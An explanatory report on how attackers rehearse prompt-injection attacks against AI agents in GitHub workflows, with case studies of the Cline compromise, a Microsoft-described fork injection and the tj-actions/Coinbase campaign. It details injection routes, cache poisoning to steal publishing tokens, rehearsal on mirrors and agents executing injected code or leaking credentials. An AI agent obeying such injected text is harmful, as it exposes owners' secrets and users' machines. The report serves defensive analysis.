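# How attackers rehearse against public AI agents, and which defences still hold

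## Public AI agents and what counts as a rehearsal

An AI agent is a language model that can act through tools, such as reading files, running commands or posting comments. Many software projects now run agents on GitHub, a platform where programmers discuss code and store each project's files in a repository. Outsiders report faults or ask for features by opening issues, and propose changes to the code through pull requests. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) distinguishes four roles for the agents that read this text. Triage agents label new issues and spot duplicates, review agents comment on pull requests, continuous integration (CI) agents run commands inside automated build and test jobs, and coding agents write the changes themselves.

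A public deployment is an agent that processes text from people outside the organisation that runs it. Customer-service chatbots are one example. Agents on GitHub are another, and outsiders can read an unusual amount of their set-up. An attacker can therefore rehearse, which means trying the attack somewhere other than the live target to learn whether it works. The live target is the deployment the attacker ultimately wants to affect.

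### One issue, from report to label

Suppose a user opens an issue to report that a program crashes whenever a file name contains a space. The repository has a workflow file, which sets when an automated job runs and what tools and permissions it has. GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows* lists opening an issue as a trigger, provided the workflow file is on the default branch, the main line of the project's code. Anyone can read that branch in a public repository, so an outsider can see the file that governs the job. When the issue triggers the workflow, GitHub starts a runner, the temporary machine that carries out the job.

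*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traces what happens next in a simplified version of the issue labeller in the repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One job builds a prompt from the maintainers' request to choose labels and the issue's title and body, copied in as the user wrote them. The agent returns a list of labels in a fixed format, and a separate job attaches them to the issue. One setting in the workflow file lets any GitHub user start this process. The crash report gets a label such as "bug" before any maintainer has looked at it.

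The agent needs credentials, which GitHub calls secrets, including at least a key for the model it runs on. Microsoft explained in June 2026 that the runner may also receive a repository access token, cloud credentials and tokens for publishing software packages, depending on the workflow file. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), everything in such a job shares one trust domain by default, so an agent that goes wrong can reach authentication secrets and contact any server.

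Two agents with the same task can carry very different risks, depending on what they are allowed to do. GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, publishes a sample bug-triage workflow with read-only permissions and a fixed list of labels the agent may apply. Whatever a stranger writes, the worst that agent can visibly do is apply a wrong label. A triage agent with a command shell and a publishing token can do far more. Some jobs also require wider permissions than labelling does. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes an agent at the software company Elastic that opens a new issue for each newly identified build failure.

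Wang and colleagues examined 1,033 reusable components for AI-assisted jobs and found that only 21 explicitly restrict who can call them. Workflow developers can add their own checks, so this figure does not measure the share of deployments that are open. In a separate search of 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories, the team confirmed 496 exploitable vulnerabilities, and a single workflow can contain more than one. They assumed an attacker who can open issues, comment or submit pull requests but cannot touch the workflow files, settings or secrets.

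### Prompt injection

The labeller's prompt reaches the model as a single sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. The sequence contains both the maintainers' request and the stranger's report, and the model computes its answer from all of it. A well-written conventional program can send a database its command through one channel and the user's data through another, so that a name typed into a form never becomes a command. A language model has no such separation. It has to infer from a passage's meaning whether the passage is an instruction, and the stranger may have written the text to be taken as one. Developers can put markers around the report or train the model to disregard orders inside it. These measures can make the model less likely to follow such orders, but as Nakibly and Babo put it, the model still has no reliable mechanism for telling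 instructions from data.

Prompt injection exploits this weakness by placing text in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, separates direct injection, where the attacker is a user of the model, from indirect injection, where the model takes in the text from another source during normal operation. A GitHub issue is an indirect route. The attacker can write the instructions in ordinary sentences and hide them in a comment that GitHub leaves out of the displayed page but passes to the agent in full.

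Wang and colleagues found that, in the labelling workflow, such text can steer the agent's own use of tools or shape the list of labels that the separate job then trusts. Removing the agent's tools prevents only the first. In the Cline case, an attack that began with an injection through an issue ended with the unauthorised release of a software package.

Injections often fail. Nakibly and Babo replayed 43 attacks they had found on GitHub against five current models, giving each model imitation tools and recording one response to each attack. Four models never carried out the injected instruction, and the smallest and fastest did so in 8 cases (19%). The replays only approximate the real deployments, which have different prompts and safeguards. But they show why an attacker would want to experiment, because the same text can fail on one model and succeed on another, and the attacker can't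 tell which will happen from reading the workflow file.

Those 43 attacks came from a search of about 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments, a rate of roughly one in 3.3 million. The search covered only text hidden from human readers, so the true number is higher. Nine of the attacks named tools or output fields that appear only in the target's workflow definitions, so Nakibly and Babo conclude that the attackers had read them. This is evidence that the attackers studied their targets, but it doesn't show whether they tried the attacks beforehand. The census could not settle this because it excluded injections that owners had planted in their own repositories to test their own agents, and an attacker's trial in their own repository could look the same.

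### Rehearsal in MITRE's terms

MITRE's ATLAS groups attacks by tactic (the attacker's aim at a given stage) and technique (a way of achieving that aim). Its July 2026 version has 16 tactics and no entry called "rehearsal". The nearest is the tactic AI Attack Staging, in which adversaries use their knowledge of and access to the target system to tailor an attack. Staging is broader than rehearsal because it also includes poisoning the target's model. MITRE adds that some of these techniques can be performed offline and are "thus difficult to mitigate". This conclusion comes from reasoning that a control on the owner's system can act only on what reaches that system, not from measurement.

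Three techniques together describe the course of a rehearsal.

**Acquire Public AI Artifacts** is a gathering step in which attackers search for models, data and configurations that a victim uses or that resemble the victim's own. In April 2026 MITRE added a sub-technique for AI agent configurations, which include system prompts (the standing instructions an agent receives), tool settings, workflows and deployment files. *MITRE ATLAS Attack Pattern*, a 2024 copy of the catalogue from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists the parent technique under the tactic Resource Development. MITRE notes that victims may learn who has fetched the artifacts if they host them themselves, which is not the case for a repository on GitHub.

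**Create Proxy AI Model** means obtaining a stand-in for the target's model, so that the attacker can simulate complete access to it offline. The attacker may train one on similar data, imitate the target's model by collecting its answers, or take an existing model off the shelf. The entry dates from 2021 and describes copying the model. An agent also has a prompt, tools, permissions and a runner, which a stand-in model does not reproduce. But if the agent runs on a commercial model, the attacker can pay to use the same one.

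The ATLAS technique **Verify Attack** comes closest to rehearsal. The attacker confirms that an attack works, through a model's API or on an offline copy, and carries it out later at a time of their choosing. MITRE warns that this "may be hard to detect", because the attacker needs few queries and the victim can't see any that run on an offline copy. The technique is slightly broader than rehearsal as defined above, because it includes trials on the live target when the victim runs the API. ATLAS grades Verify Attack as "Demonstrated", one step below "Realized", the grade for techniques seen in real incidents.

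MITRE also keeps a catalogue of defences, D3FEND, which connects attacks to countermeasures through the files, accounts and other digital objects that both involve. Its pages for these techniques, *Verify Attack* and *Create Proxy AI Model*, list no such objects yet, and MITRE invites contributions. Defenders will therefore find no countermeasures there, though this does not prove that none exist.

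### Four places to try an attack

What an owner can learn about a trial depends on where it happens.

| Place of trial | What the attacker uses | Who can observe it | What reaches the live target's owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A private copy | The project's files and workflow, with the attacker's own secrets | The attacker, plus any platform or model vendor whose services the copy uses | Nothing |
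| A copy that others can see | A public copy of the repository | The platform and anyone who finds the copy | No report of the trials, though the owner can look for them |
| The same commercial product | The target's model or hosted agent, under the attacker's own account | The vendor | Nothing, unless the vendor passes on a warning |
| The live target | A real issue, pull request or comment | The owner, the platform and the vendor, and in a public repository any reader | The submitted text and the record of the job |

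GitHub offers two main ways of copying a repository. A fork is a copy under another account that stays linked to the original. A mirror is a separate copy without that link, and it can be private. GitHub's *Duplicating a repository* explains how to make a mirror and update it as the original changes. Neither kind of copy includes the owner's secrets, so whoever runs the agent in it must supply their own. Researchers already work with realistic replicas. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) ran actual workflows in temporary repositories because simulated tools don't reproduce the platform's real permission boundaries or its handling of credentials.

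Even when an attacker rehearses on a private copy of an agent, someone else can usually see the prompts. If the target runs on a commercial model, a faithful copy has to call that model, and its vendor receives every prompt. Only an attacker who runs a downloadable model on their own hardware can keep the prompts from everyone else, and that copy may be less accurate.

Forks are much more exposed. According to GitHub's *Forks*, every fork of a public repository is itself public, and its owner cannot change that setting alone. The original's owner can read all of its forks, and commits (saved changes to the files) can remain accessible after someone deletes the fork that held them. GitHub can also start a job in the original repository whenever someone forks it. But each fork has its own issues and automated jobs, so learning of a new fork does not show the owner what trials take place inside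 it. Popular projects may have thousands of forks, nearly all innocent. Microsoft reported one fork of a large documentation project that it believes an attacker was using to test injections. A public mirror is harder to find because GitHub does not link it to the original.

GitHub partly prevents this in GitHub Agentic Workflows, its system for writing agent jobs in plain language. A built-in condition skips every job in a fork, according to GitHub's *Fork Support*. The same page says that the jobs will run in a user's own copy that GitHub does not treat as a fork, once the user configures their own secrets. The condition prevents accidental runs with an incomplete configuration but does little to stop someone who deliberately makes a separate copy.

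An attacker who rehearses on the same commercial product doesn't need a copy of the repository. MITRE points out that many systems rely on the same models and so share their vulnerabilities, which lets an adversary find a weakness through their own access and then attack applications built on that model. The vendor sees the account and its requests but may be unable to tell which deployment they are meant for. Resellers make this harder by spreading their customers' requests over many accounts and cloud platforms.

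Attackers practise elsewhere mainly because an attack on the live target "may be noticed", in MITRE's words. But visible attacks are not always removed. When Nakibly and Babo rechecked their 43 attacks in November 2026, 34 were still online with the hidden text intact, some in issues that maintainers had closed. Only one of the attacked projects had deleted the item. Maintainers may have noticed others and left them up, but any agent that came across the text could still read it.

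### What three common defences assume

Owners of public agents often rely on secrecy, rate limits and anomaly detection. Each of these defences depends on an assumption about where an attacker rehearses.

Secrecy means withholding the agent's prompt, tools or filters, on the assumption that an outsider without these details cannot build a useful copy and must experiment on the live target. A public workflow file reveals the trigger, the permissions and often the prompt, so for many GitHub agents secrecy can protect only what is kept outside the repository. The hidden parts matter less when transfer is high, meaning that attacks that work on a copy usually work on the live target too.

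A rate limit caps how many requests one account, or all users together, can make in a given period. It helps against prompt injection only if the attacker needs many attempts and makes them on the public agent, where the owner can count them. Someone who tests 200 wordings on a private copy and submits only the last to the public agent uses one request. A rate limit still helps against attackers who do not rehearse, and against people who flood an agent to run up its owner's bills, which MITRE lists as a separate technique.

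Anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs or behaviour. Some detectors judge each request alone. Others, called stateful detectors, look for suspicious patterns across many requests, such as one account sending a series of slightly altered issues. A stateful detector on the live target misses the failed attempts in a rehearsal because the attacker makes them on a different system. A detector that judges single requests can still catch the finished attack when it arrives, unless the attacker has practised against a copy of that detector. The vendor of a commercial model is better placed to detect a series of trials, because those made under the attacker's own account run on the vendor's servers, which the target's owner cannot see.

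## Which known attacks were rehearsed, and how strong the evidence is

Few published investigations describe anyone trying out an attack on a copy of an AI agent, and those few do not all support the same conclusion. They can be sorted into three grades. Trials are directly observed when public records or the tester's own account show attempts on a copy. Rehearsal is inferred when investigators saw an attempt on a copy but had to judge its purpose themselves. The evidence shows only preparation when someone wrote code, opened accounts or sold tools, with no sign of a trial before the attack.

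None of the cases below shows one attacker testing a prompt injection on a copy of the target and then using it on the live one. In the closest case, the compromise of the coding assistant Cline in early 2026, a security researcher ran the trials and somebody else carried out the attack. In the tj-actions compromise of March 2025, a single attacker did practise first, but without prompt injection.

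### An injection in a fork of a documentation project

The fork that Microsoft described in June 2026 was part of the fork network of a major open-source documentation project. An AI agent in the fork handled new issues, which any user could open. The agent could search the repository, read its files and propose changes in a pull request without human oversight.

Someone opened an issue that looked like a request for diagnostic telemetry (automatic reports on how software is running). The issue listed operations for the agent to carry out in order, without arguing or trying to persuade it. The agent followed them, finding the right documentation page and adding an invisible image element that carried a script. Nobody had merged the change. If a maintainer or an automated job had merged it, the documentation site would have run the script in visitors' browsers and sent the tokens that keep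 them logged in to the attacker's server.

Microsoft observed this activity but inferred its purpose. It wrote that "we believe" the actor was using a fork to learn which payloads work "before disclosing or exploiting them". A payload is the part of an attack that does the intended work. The case therefore counts as inferred rehearsal.

Microsoft leaves out several facts that would raise or lower the grade. It does not name the project or the actor, or date the issue. It lists no earlier failed versions, which would have looked like testing, and no matching attack on the original project, which would have shown what the testing was for. It also does not say who ran the agent in the fork. Secrets do not carry over to a fork, so somebody deliberately gave this agent its own credentials. If the actor did that, rehearsal is the likely explanation, but if another developer did, the fork may have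 been the live target.

Disclosure is as plausible an aim as exploitation, because security researchers also test attacks on a copy before reporting them. In the same investigation, Microsoft's team set up a lab workflow around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had an AI model probe it from the outside for an hour, which produced nothing useful. The researchers then gave the model the source code of the GitHub component that runs the agent, steered its analysis and tested variations. They found that an injected instruction could make the agent read out credentials held on the runner. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic had fixed it by 5 May. An outsider who saw only the trials could not have told whether a researcher or an attacker was running them.

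### The Cline compromise

Cline is an open-source coding assistant that programmers install as an editor extension or a command-line program. Its makers report five million installations, so an attacker who can publish a new version can run code on many developers' computers.

Two people reconstructed most of what happened. Adnan Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, described how he found the flaw, tested it and tried to report it. Michael Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, traced the attacker through public archives of GitHub activity using Raptor, an AI tool for security investigations. The times below are in UTC. Bargury also gives some in US Eastern time, which puts the attack on the evening of 27 January.

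| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline's maintainers add an AI agent that triages new issues. Any GitHub user can trigger it, and it has broad tools. |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. |
| 2 January | Khan's test issues are visible on a public mirror of Cline's repository. |
| 8 January | Khan emails a Cline developer and gets no reply. |
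| 18 January | Khan messages Cline's chief executive and gets no reply. |
| 26 January | An unknown account, glthub-actions, first appears in the public record. |
| 28 January, 03:39 | The account forks Cline's repository. |
| 28 January, 03:51 | The account opens an issue on the live repository with an injection in its title. About five minutes later it closes the issue and changes the title to "user error". |
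| 28 to 31 January | The account opens and closes further test issues on the live repository. |
| 31 January to 3 February | Cline's nightly release jobs fail in an unusual way. |
| 7 February | Khan sends a last email and receives only a ticket number. |
| 9 February | Khan publishes his findings. Cline removes the vulnerable workflow about 30 minutes later and replaces its credentials, but deletes the wrong publishing token. |
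| 10 February | An anonymous sender tells Khan that they hold working Cline credentials. Khan forwards the message to Cline. |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked every earlier token. |
| 17 February, 11:26 | Someone uses the surviving token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. |
| 17 February, 19:30 | Cline marks that version as one not to use. It also revokes the correct token that day. |

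#### Khan's trials

Khan's mirror was a close copy. He changed the workflow only to log more detail, and he supplied his own key for the same Claude model that Cline used. Bargury counted at least nine test issues on the mirror. The earliest were harmless requests for the agent to list the files in a folder. Later ones were requests to install a package, and the last group pointed the agent to a particular piece of code. According to Khan, the agent ran that code in every attempt.

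There is direct evidence of these trials, both in Khan's own account and in records that Bargury could check. Their purpose is also clear, because Khan had reported the flaw the day before. When he later came under suspicion over the unauthorised release, he added a note saying that he had not conducted overt testing on Cline's own repository and had used a mirror to confirm the injection. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026) reproduces the note.

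The trials covered only the beginning of the attack that Khan warned about. He describes reproducing the injection on the mirror, but not stealing the tokens used to publish Cline. The triage job held a key for the AI model but none of those tokens, which belonged to a separate job that released a new build every night. The two jobs shared a cache, a store of files that GitHub keeps so that later jobs don't have to download them again. Code that ran in the triage job could leave altered files in the cache, and the release job would load them while holding the tokens. Khan knew this technique from earlier research and had published a tool that automates it. He read in Cline's workflow files that the release job used the cache, and he warned that the tokens for nightly builds could also publish ordinary releases.

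#### What the attacker reused

The injection that reached the live repository on 28 January used Khan's text. In an earlier post, *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline's Supply-Chain Compromise*, Bargury wrote that the issue's title matched the text of Khan's test exactly. Both contained the same invented package name. Khan published his article twelve days later, so the attacker cannot have copied the text from there. Khan confirmed to Bargury that the mirror had been public "until recently". Bargury concluded that the attacker had probably been watching Khan's public activity on GitHub.

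This is a strong inference, though nobody saw the attacker read the mirror. Two people working independently would be very unlikely to describe the flaw to the agent in the same sentences. They could easily both find the flaw, because other researchers had already described this type of misconfiguration in public.

The attacker's own fork was probably preparation rather than rehearsal, because only twelve minutes passed between its creation and the injected issue. The attacker put malicious code in the fork, and the injected text directed Cline's agent to that code through an address that appeared to belong to the original repository. Such an address works because GitHub stores the commits of a fork and its original together. Khan had also made a fork with test commits on 2 January, alongside the mirror where he posted his test issues.

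The attacker may still have practised in private. The account had been active for two days before it approached Cline, and Bargury writes that it "began testing similar techniques" on 26 January. But the activity he documents from those days involved no AI agent. It concerned a test repository of the software company New Relic and a different flaw, in how an automated job handled branch names.

#### More trials on the live repository

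After the first injected issue, the account kept opening and closing issues on Cline's live repository until 31 January. These were not rehearsals, because Cline's maintainers could have seen them. They suggest that the text Khan had tested did not complete the attack on the first attempt.

There is a possible reason in the nightly builds. Khan had been checking Cline's public job records since he reported the flaw, and between 31 January and 3 February he found release jobs that had failed in a way he recognised. His own cache tool leaves the same trace when one of its altered files does not run properly on the target. The failures therefore came from the later part of the attack, which Khan had worked out from the files but does not report testing on the mirror. The injection had worked every time on the mirror. Judging by the public record, the token theft seems to have needed some debugging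 on the real system.

This reading has a gap, because a successful theft might not have left a failed job, so the attacker could have obtained the tokens on any night after 28 January. Bargury names the first injected issue as the way in. Khan, writing on 9 February before Bargury's analysis, was more careful and called the triage workflow only the most obvious route. There is very good evidence that somebody sent Khan's injection to the live agent, but weaker evidence for exactly which issue led to the tokens.

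The order of events matters more to the owner of such an agent than the missing night. The successful wording reached Cline in a single issue, so a cap on the number of issues would not have stopped it. The attempts that followed produced at least three days of repeated, unusual activity from one new account that Cline could have noticed, but the workflow stayed in place until Khan went public.

#### The token that survived

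Cline responded quickly once Khan's article appeared. It removed the agent's workflow, stopped the release jobs from using the cache and began to replace its credentials. But it deleted the wrong token for npm, the public registry from which programmers download JavaScript packages, including Cline's command-line program. The exposed token continued to work.

Cline had a second chance to notice on 10 February, when Khan passed on the anonymous message from someone who claimed to hold valid credentials for npm and for Open VSX, a registry of editor extensions. Cline replied the next day that it had rotated all its credentials. It had also compared its published releases, including 41 versions on npm, with its source code and found no unauthorised ones. That audit could detect a stolen token only if someone had already misused it.

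Six days later someone used it to publish a new version of Cline. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, carries Cline's advisory on the release. The new version added one instruction, which installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, on the user's computer. The main program was byte-for-byte identical to the previous version. The release stayed available for about eight hours. According to the AI Incident Database, Cline found no evidence that anyone had gained access to user data.

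#### Demonstration or attack

Bargury judged the evidence "consistent with a security research demonstration rather than a malicious campaign". The payload was harmless compared with what the token allowed. The account's other known target, the New Relic repository, had been set up to invite researchers to look for flaws, and the account used a tool that security testers commonly use to check whether a target has contacted them. Bargury inferred from this, with high confidence, that the account's owner hunted for bugs in the hope of rewards. If the same person sent the anonymous message of 10 February, it would also fit someone who wanted Cline to act.

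There are reasons to doubt that this was only a demonstration. The account's name imitated that of GitHub's own automation, with a lower-case L in place of an i. Its owner hid the first issue within minutes, and whoever held the token installed software on strangers' computers without asking them, which a demonstration did not require. Public records do not directly identify who published the release, and Khan only presumed that it was the person who had exploited the flaw. The motive has little bearing on the grade, because the attacker would have used Khan's trials in the same way for a demonstration or a theft.

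In the Cline case, the trials were observed directly, but their reuse is inferred. The case also shows a risk in responsible testing. Khan used a mirror to avoid disturbing the live repository, but the mirror was public, so a stranger could take a tested injection from it before Cline had answered his report.

### The tj-actions compromise and the trials aimed at Coinbase

The fullest record of a single attacker practising before a live attack comes from the March 2025 attack on tj-actions/changed-files, a component that more than 23,000 repositories used in their automated jobs. The attacker altered the component so that it printed each job's secrets into the job's log. The Hacker News (2025) reported an estimate by the security company Endor Labs that only 218 repositories had exposed secrets, and that most of these secrets were tokens that expire when a job ends.

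Gil, Hahami and colleagues (2025), in *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack*, reconstructed the campaign for Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The attacker moved from project to project by stealing a series of access tokens. The first came from a maintainer of SpotBugs, a tool that looks for errors in code, in December 2024. In March 2025, the next token gave the attacker access to reviewdog, a group of components that tj-actions relied on.

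#### Two forks and 28 commits

At 17:06 UTC on 11 March 2025, an account with a random-looking name forked one of reviewdog's repositories and added 13 commits. A quarter of an hour later, it forked a second one and added 15. The commits contained various payloads, some identical to malicious code the attacker used in the campaign. Other commits cleaned up earlier changes.

The last recorded activity in the two forks came at about 18:18. At 18:42 the attacker redirected a version tag of the live reviewdog component to malicious code. (A tag is a label, such as "v1", that tells other projects which commit to use.) The tag pointed to clean code again at 20:31. An owner who noticed the first fork the moment it appeared would have had only about an hour and a half to work out what it was for before the attack. Researchers at the company StepSecurity detected the compromise of tj-actions three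 days later, on 14 March.

Gil and colleagues describe these 28 commits as preparation for the infection and do not report that any of the code ran inside the forks. The forks also served to deliver the code, by the same route through GitHub's shared storage that the Cline attacker used ten months later. From the commits alone, we can only infer a rehearsal, because so many variants in so short a time look like trial and error.

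#### Practice on Coinbase's workflow

The attacker's next actions are better evidence. On 12 March, a second account forked three repositories of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase within four minutes. It changed only one of them, agentkit, a toolkit for building AI agents that make blockchain transactions. Five days earlier, Coinbase had added a workflow to agentkit that depended on version tag v39 of tj-actions/changed-files.

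The account opened pull requests from its own branches within its fork of agentkit. It repeatedly edited the same workflow file and switched the reference to the tj-actions component between four commits, all of which were later deleted. It also experimented with releasing a nightly build. It had also forked the tj-actions component, where it practised creating and deleting two tags, one of which was v39.

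A third account took over on the evening of 13 March. It forked agentkit and made six commits, three of which switched the workflow's reference to or from a malicious commit in the real tj-actions repository. By then the attacker could already write to that repository. Omer Gil told The Hacker News that the code in the malicious commit would run only if the repository belonged to Coinbase.

The last recorded action in the third account's fork came at 13:49 on 14 March. At 15:10 Coinbase's real workflow ran the malicious version and leaked a token with write access to agentkit.

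These trials are directly observed. The attacker worked on forks of both repositories that the plan depended on, used the target's own workflow file and practised changing the tag that the target would load. Gil and colleagues write of "preparations and testing" when summing up the three accounts. Their record consists of edits, tags and pull requests but includes no results from jobs in the forks, so the attacker's success rate there is unknown.

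The rehearsed attack obtained a token from Coinbase, but an outside researcher alerted the company, and a maintainer removed the workflow at 16:37. Coinbase said the attack had not damaged agentkit or any other asset. At 16:57 the attacker redirected every tag of tj-actions/changed-files to malicious code, which exposed the whole operation the same day. Gil hypothesises that the attacker feared losing access to the component and decided to act quickly. If so, the attacker had practised the careful, narrow attack on Coinbase but improvised the noisy one that became famous.

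#### How much of the record survived

Gil and colleagues at first found no suspicious forks of the compromised repositories, because the accounts that had made them no longer existed on GitHub. They later recovered the commits through the original repositories, because GitHub's shared storage had kept them.

They suspect that the attacker arranged the disappearance. GitHub forbids certain disposable email addresses and hides accounts that use them, along with all their activity. An attacker could register with an ordinary address, run the trials and then switch to a forbidden one. GitHub neither confirmed nor denied this when The Hacker News asked. Whether or not the attacker planned it, a public project's owner who checks its list of forks after an incident may find that the important one is missing.

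### Other reports from 2026

Two more reports from 2026 describe attackers improving their methods, and neither documents a trial on a copy.

*Six Accounts, One Actor* (2026), by the cloud-security company Wiz, describes prt-scan, a campaign that exploited a setting that lets an outsider's pull request start a job with access to secrets. The campaign did not use prompt injection. Wiz traced it to 11 March 2026, three weeks before anyone reported it publicly. The first account, "testedbefore", opened ten malicious pull requests against small repositories, and a second opened 47 against larger ones. By 2 April the attacker was using AI to adapt the attack to each project's programming language and opened more than 475 pull requests in 26 hours.

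Wiz describes the early activity as probing. It does not meet the definition of rehearsal, because the small repositories were real projects that belonged to other people, and the attacker would have kept any secrets obtained from them. The attacker did fork every target, but an outside contributor usually has to do that to submit a pull request, so a fork made shortly before an attack is weak evidence of rehearsal unless there is also a record of what the attacker did in it, as there is for the copy of agentkit.

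The campaign also gives some idea of what an attacker loses by not rehearsing. Wiz analysed more than 450 attempts and found that fewer than one in ten succeeded, mostly against small hobby projects. Several parts of the payload needed permission to write to the repository, which the stolen tokens usually lacked. Wiz writes that the attacker failed to check whether the techniques would work under GitHub's permission rules. A single run on a private repository with ordinary settings would probably have revealed the problem. Rehearsal would not have helped against well-known projects such as Sentry, which stopped the attack with measures that work regardless of the payload's quality, including a rule that a maintainer must approve a newcomer's first contribution.

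In the other report, *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*, Tarre (2026) writes that the security company Proofpoint has seen criminals on closed forums develop, refine and advertise tools for indirect prompt injection, some of them by subscription. Sellers who refine a tool presumably test it on something, but Proofpoint observed only development and sale, so this is evidence of preparation only. If the tools work, they would still matter to an agent's owner, because a buyer, like the attacker in the Cline case, could use text that somebody else had already tested.

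### Why private rehearsals leave no record

Among these reports from 2026, Microsoft's is the only one in which an unidentified person seems to have tried a prompt injection on a copy. We can infer little from the small number of known cases about how often attackers rehearse, because these cases came to light only through what the tester left public or chose to publish. The documentation project's fork and the forks of agentkit were public, and Gil and colleagues still needed special tools to find the agentkit forks. We know about Microsoft's trials in its own lab only because Microsoft wrote about them, which an attacker has no reason to do.

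If Khan had made his mirror private from the beginning, the attacker could not have copied his text, and Bargury would have had no test issues to compare with the attack. If the attacker had run the same trials on a private mirror, the first trace in Cline's repository would still have been one issue with a working injection in its title. Cline's maintainers could not have told from that issue whether its author had tested the text fifty times, copied it from somebody else or succeeded by luck on the first attempt.

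The known cases show that people test attacks on copies and that others will reuse the results, but they give no basis for estimating what share of attacks on public agents began that way. Nakibly and Babo's census of public text cannot provide that estimate either, because it left out tests in people's own repositories and could not reach private ones. An owner who finds no suspicious fork or mirror cannot conclude that nobody rehearsed an attack.

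## Working out what an outsider can copy and how well results carry over

The owner of a public agent will rarely see an attacker rehearse but can estimate how good a rehearsal could be. That depends on how much of the deployment an outsider can copy and how often an attack that works on the copy also works on the live agent. Owners can work out most of what an outsider could copy by going through their own files, but they have to rely on other people's measurements of how often attacks carry over, and those cover only some kinds of deployment.

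### What Cline's files gave away

Cline's issue-triage workflow makes a good worked example because Khan published its main settings and explained what he concluded from each.

The file contained the agent's prompt, which gave the agent the role of first responder for the Cline repository and then inserted the issue's number, title and author. An outsider could read the maintainers' instructions and see exactly where the title of a stranger's issue would appear among them.

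It named the exact model, a dated release of Claude Opus 4.5, so an attacker needed to buy access only to that model instead of testing against several versions of Claude. The software around the model was v1 of Anthropic's claude-code-action, a public component that anyone can run.

The file gave the agent eight tools for running shell commands, reading, searching, writing and editing files, fetching web pages and searching the web. An outsider could therefore judge in advance what a successful injection would let them do. A wildcard in another setting let anyone with a GitHub account start the job.

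The file named the key for Anthropic's models and the token that GitHub issues to a job for working on the repository, but it did not include their values. It also restricted what the token could do, so Khan concluded that the job directly exposed only the model key. The greater danger came from a link to another job.

Khan found the shared cache and the names of Cline's publishing tokens in the workflow files for the nightly release. These files were as public as the triage file, which didn't mention the publishing credentials. He could tell from pages outside GitHub that the nightly tokens would also work for ordinary releases, since Open VSX listed both extensions under the same publisher and both kinds of release used the same package name on npm.

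An owner's inventory has to cover every job that shares a cache, an output or a credential with the agent's job, not only the agent's own workflow file. It should also include old versions. Cline has deleted its triage workflow, but Khan's article still shows the settings, and a public repository's history usually keeps deleted files.

### Parts that appear only when the job runs

A workflow file does not contain everything that reaches the model. The agent's software may add its own instructions, shorten the stranger's text or put a warning around it. Some components keep the whole prompt in their own source code. According to the security engineer Aonan Guan, whose disclosure the website ThreatCluster reposted, Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review does this and copies a pull request's title into its prompt unchanged.

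An outsider can observe these parts by running a copy. Fendley, Liu and colleagues (2026) automated this process with JAW, a research tool described in *Comment and Control*. JAW traces the path from a public event, such as a new comment, to the agent, even across several repositories. It then runs the workflow with marked text and records the complete request sent to the model. It also calls the agent's tools directly to find which work and within what limits. Finally, it uses this information to generate and refine attacks.

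One example is Google's official component for running its Gemini agent in GitHub workflows. The workflow labelled the stranger's text as untrusted and let the agent run only a short list of shell commands. JAW still produced a working attack, and Google fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it. Warnings and command lists belong in the inventory too, because an attacker who can copy them can practise against them.

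Fendley and colleagues also show that in some deployments only a maintainer can call the agent, but the agent then reads text that a stranger wrote. The stranger can hide instructions where the maintainer is unlikely to notice them, or edit the text after the maintainer has checked it. The inventory therefore needs to cover both who can start the agent and whose text it reads.

### What a copy lacks

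A copy of an agent runs on substitute secrets. This hardly affects a test of whether the agent follows an injected instruction, because the agent reads the text the same way whichever API key it uses. But the copy may not show what the attacker can do afterwards, since the real token may have fewer rights than the attack needs, as happened in the prt-scan campaign.

An outsider can tell from the trigger whether a job will have access to secrets. By default, GitHub's standard pull request trigger withholds them when the request comes from a fork. The pull_request_target trigger does supply them, and OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* reports that most AI agent integrations need that trigger to get secrets.

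Organisation and repository settings are harder to copy, because a mirror reproduces a project's files but not its owner's choices on GitHub's settings pages. Cline told Khan that its production releases had required a maintainer's approval. A rule like that can stop an attack that would have succeeded on the mirror. A mirror also starts with an empty cache and none of the target's earlier jobs, which matters for an attack that depends on the cache, as the one on Cline did.

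An outsider also lacks the target's private data. An attacker rehearsing against an email assistant can invent a mailbox, but will not know the senders, subjects or message numbers in the real one. If the target is a triage agent that reads only a public repository, the attacker may be missing almost no data.

The provider controls the remaining parts. It can filter requests before they reach the model, retrain the model or change the agent's software, and none of this appears in the repository owner's files. In April 2026, Microsoft reported a flaw in one of these parts to Anthropic. Anthropic's component could strip credentials from the environment of shell commands, but the file-reading tool lacked the same protection. Repository owners had not chosen this design, and Anthropic's fix invalidated any earlier rehearsal that relied on the flaw.

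### Assistants for rent and agents anyone can run

An attacker who rents a commercial assistant gets the vendor's model, hidden instructions, tools and filters, though they can't read most of them. The rented account lacks the target customer's own instructions, documents and connected accounts.

GitHub added three runtime protections to its Copilot agent, according to The Register. It filtered credentials out of the agent's environment, scanned output for secrets and restricted network connections with a firewall. Guan got past all three. Even when outsiders can't read the controls on a product they rent, they may still be able to test attacks against those controls as often as their account allows.

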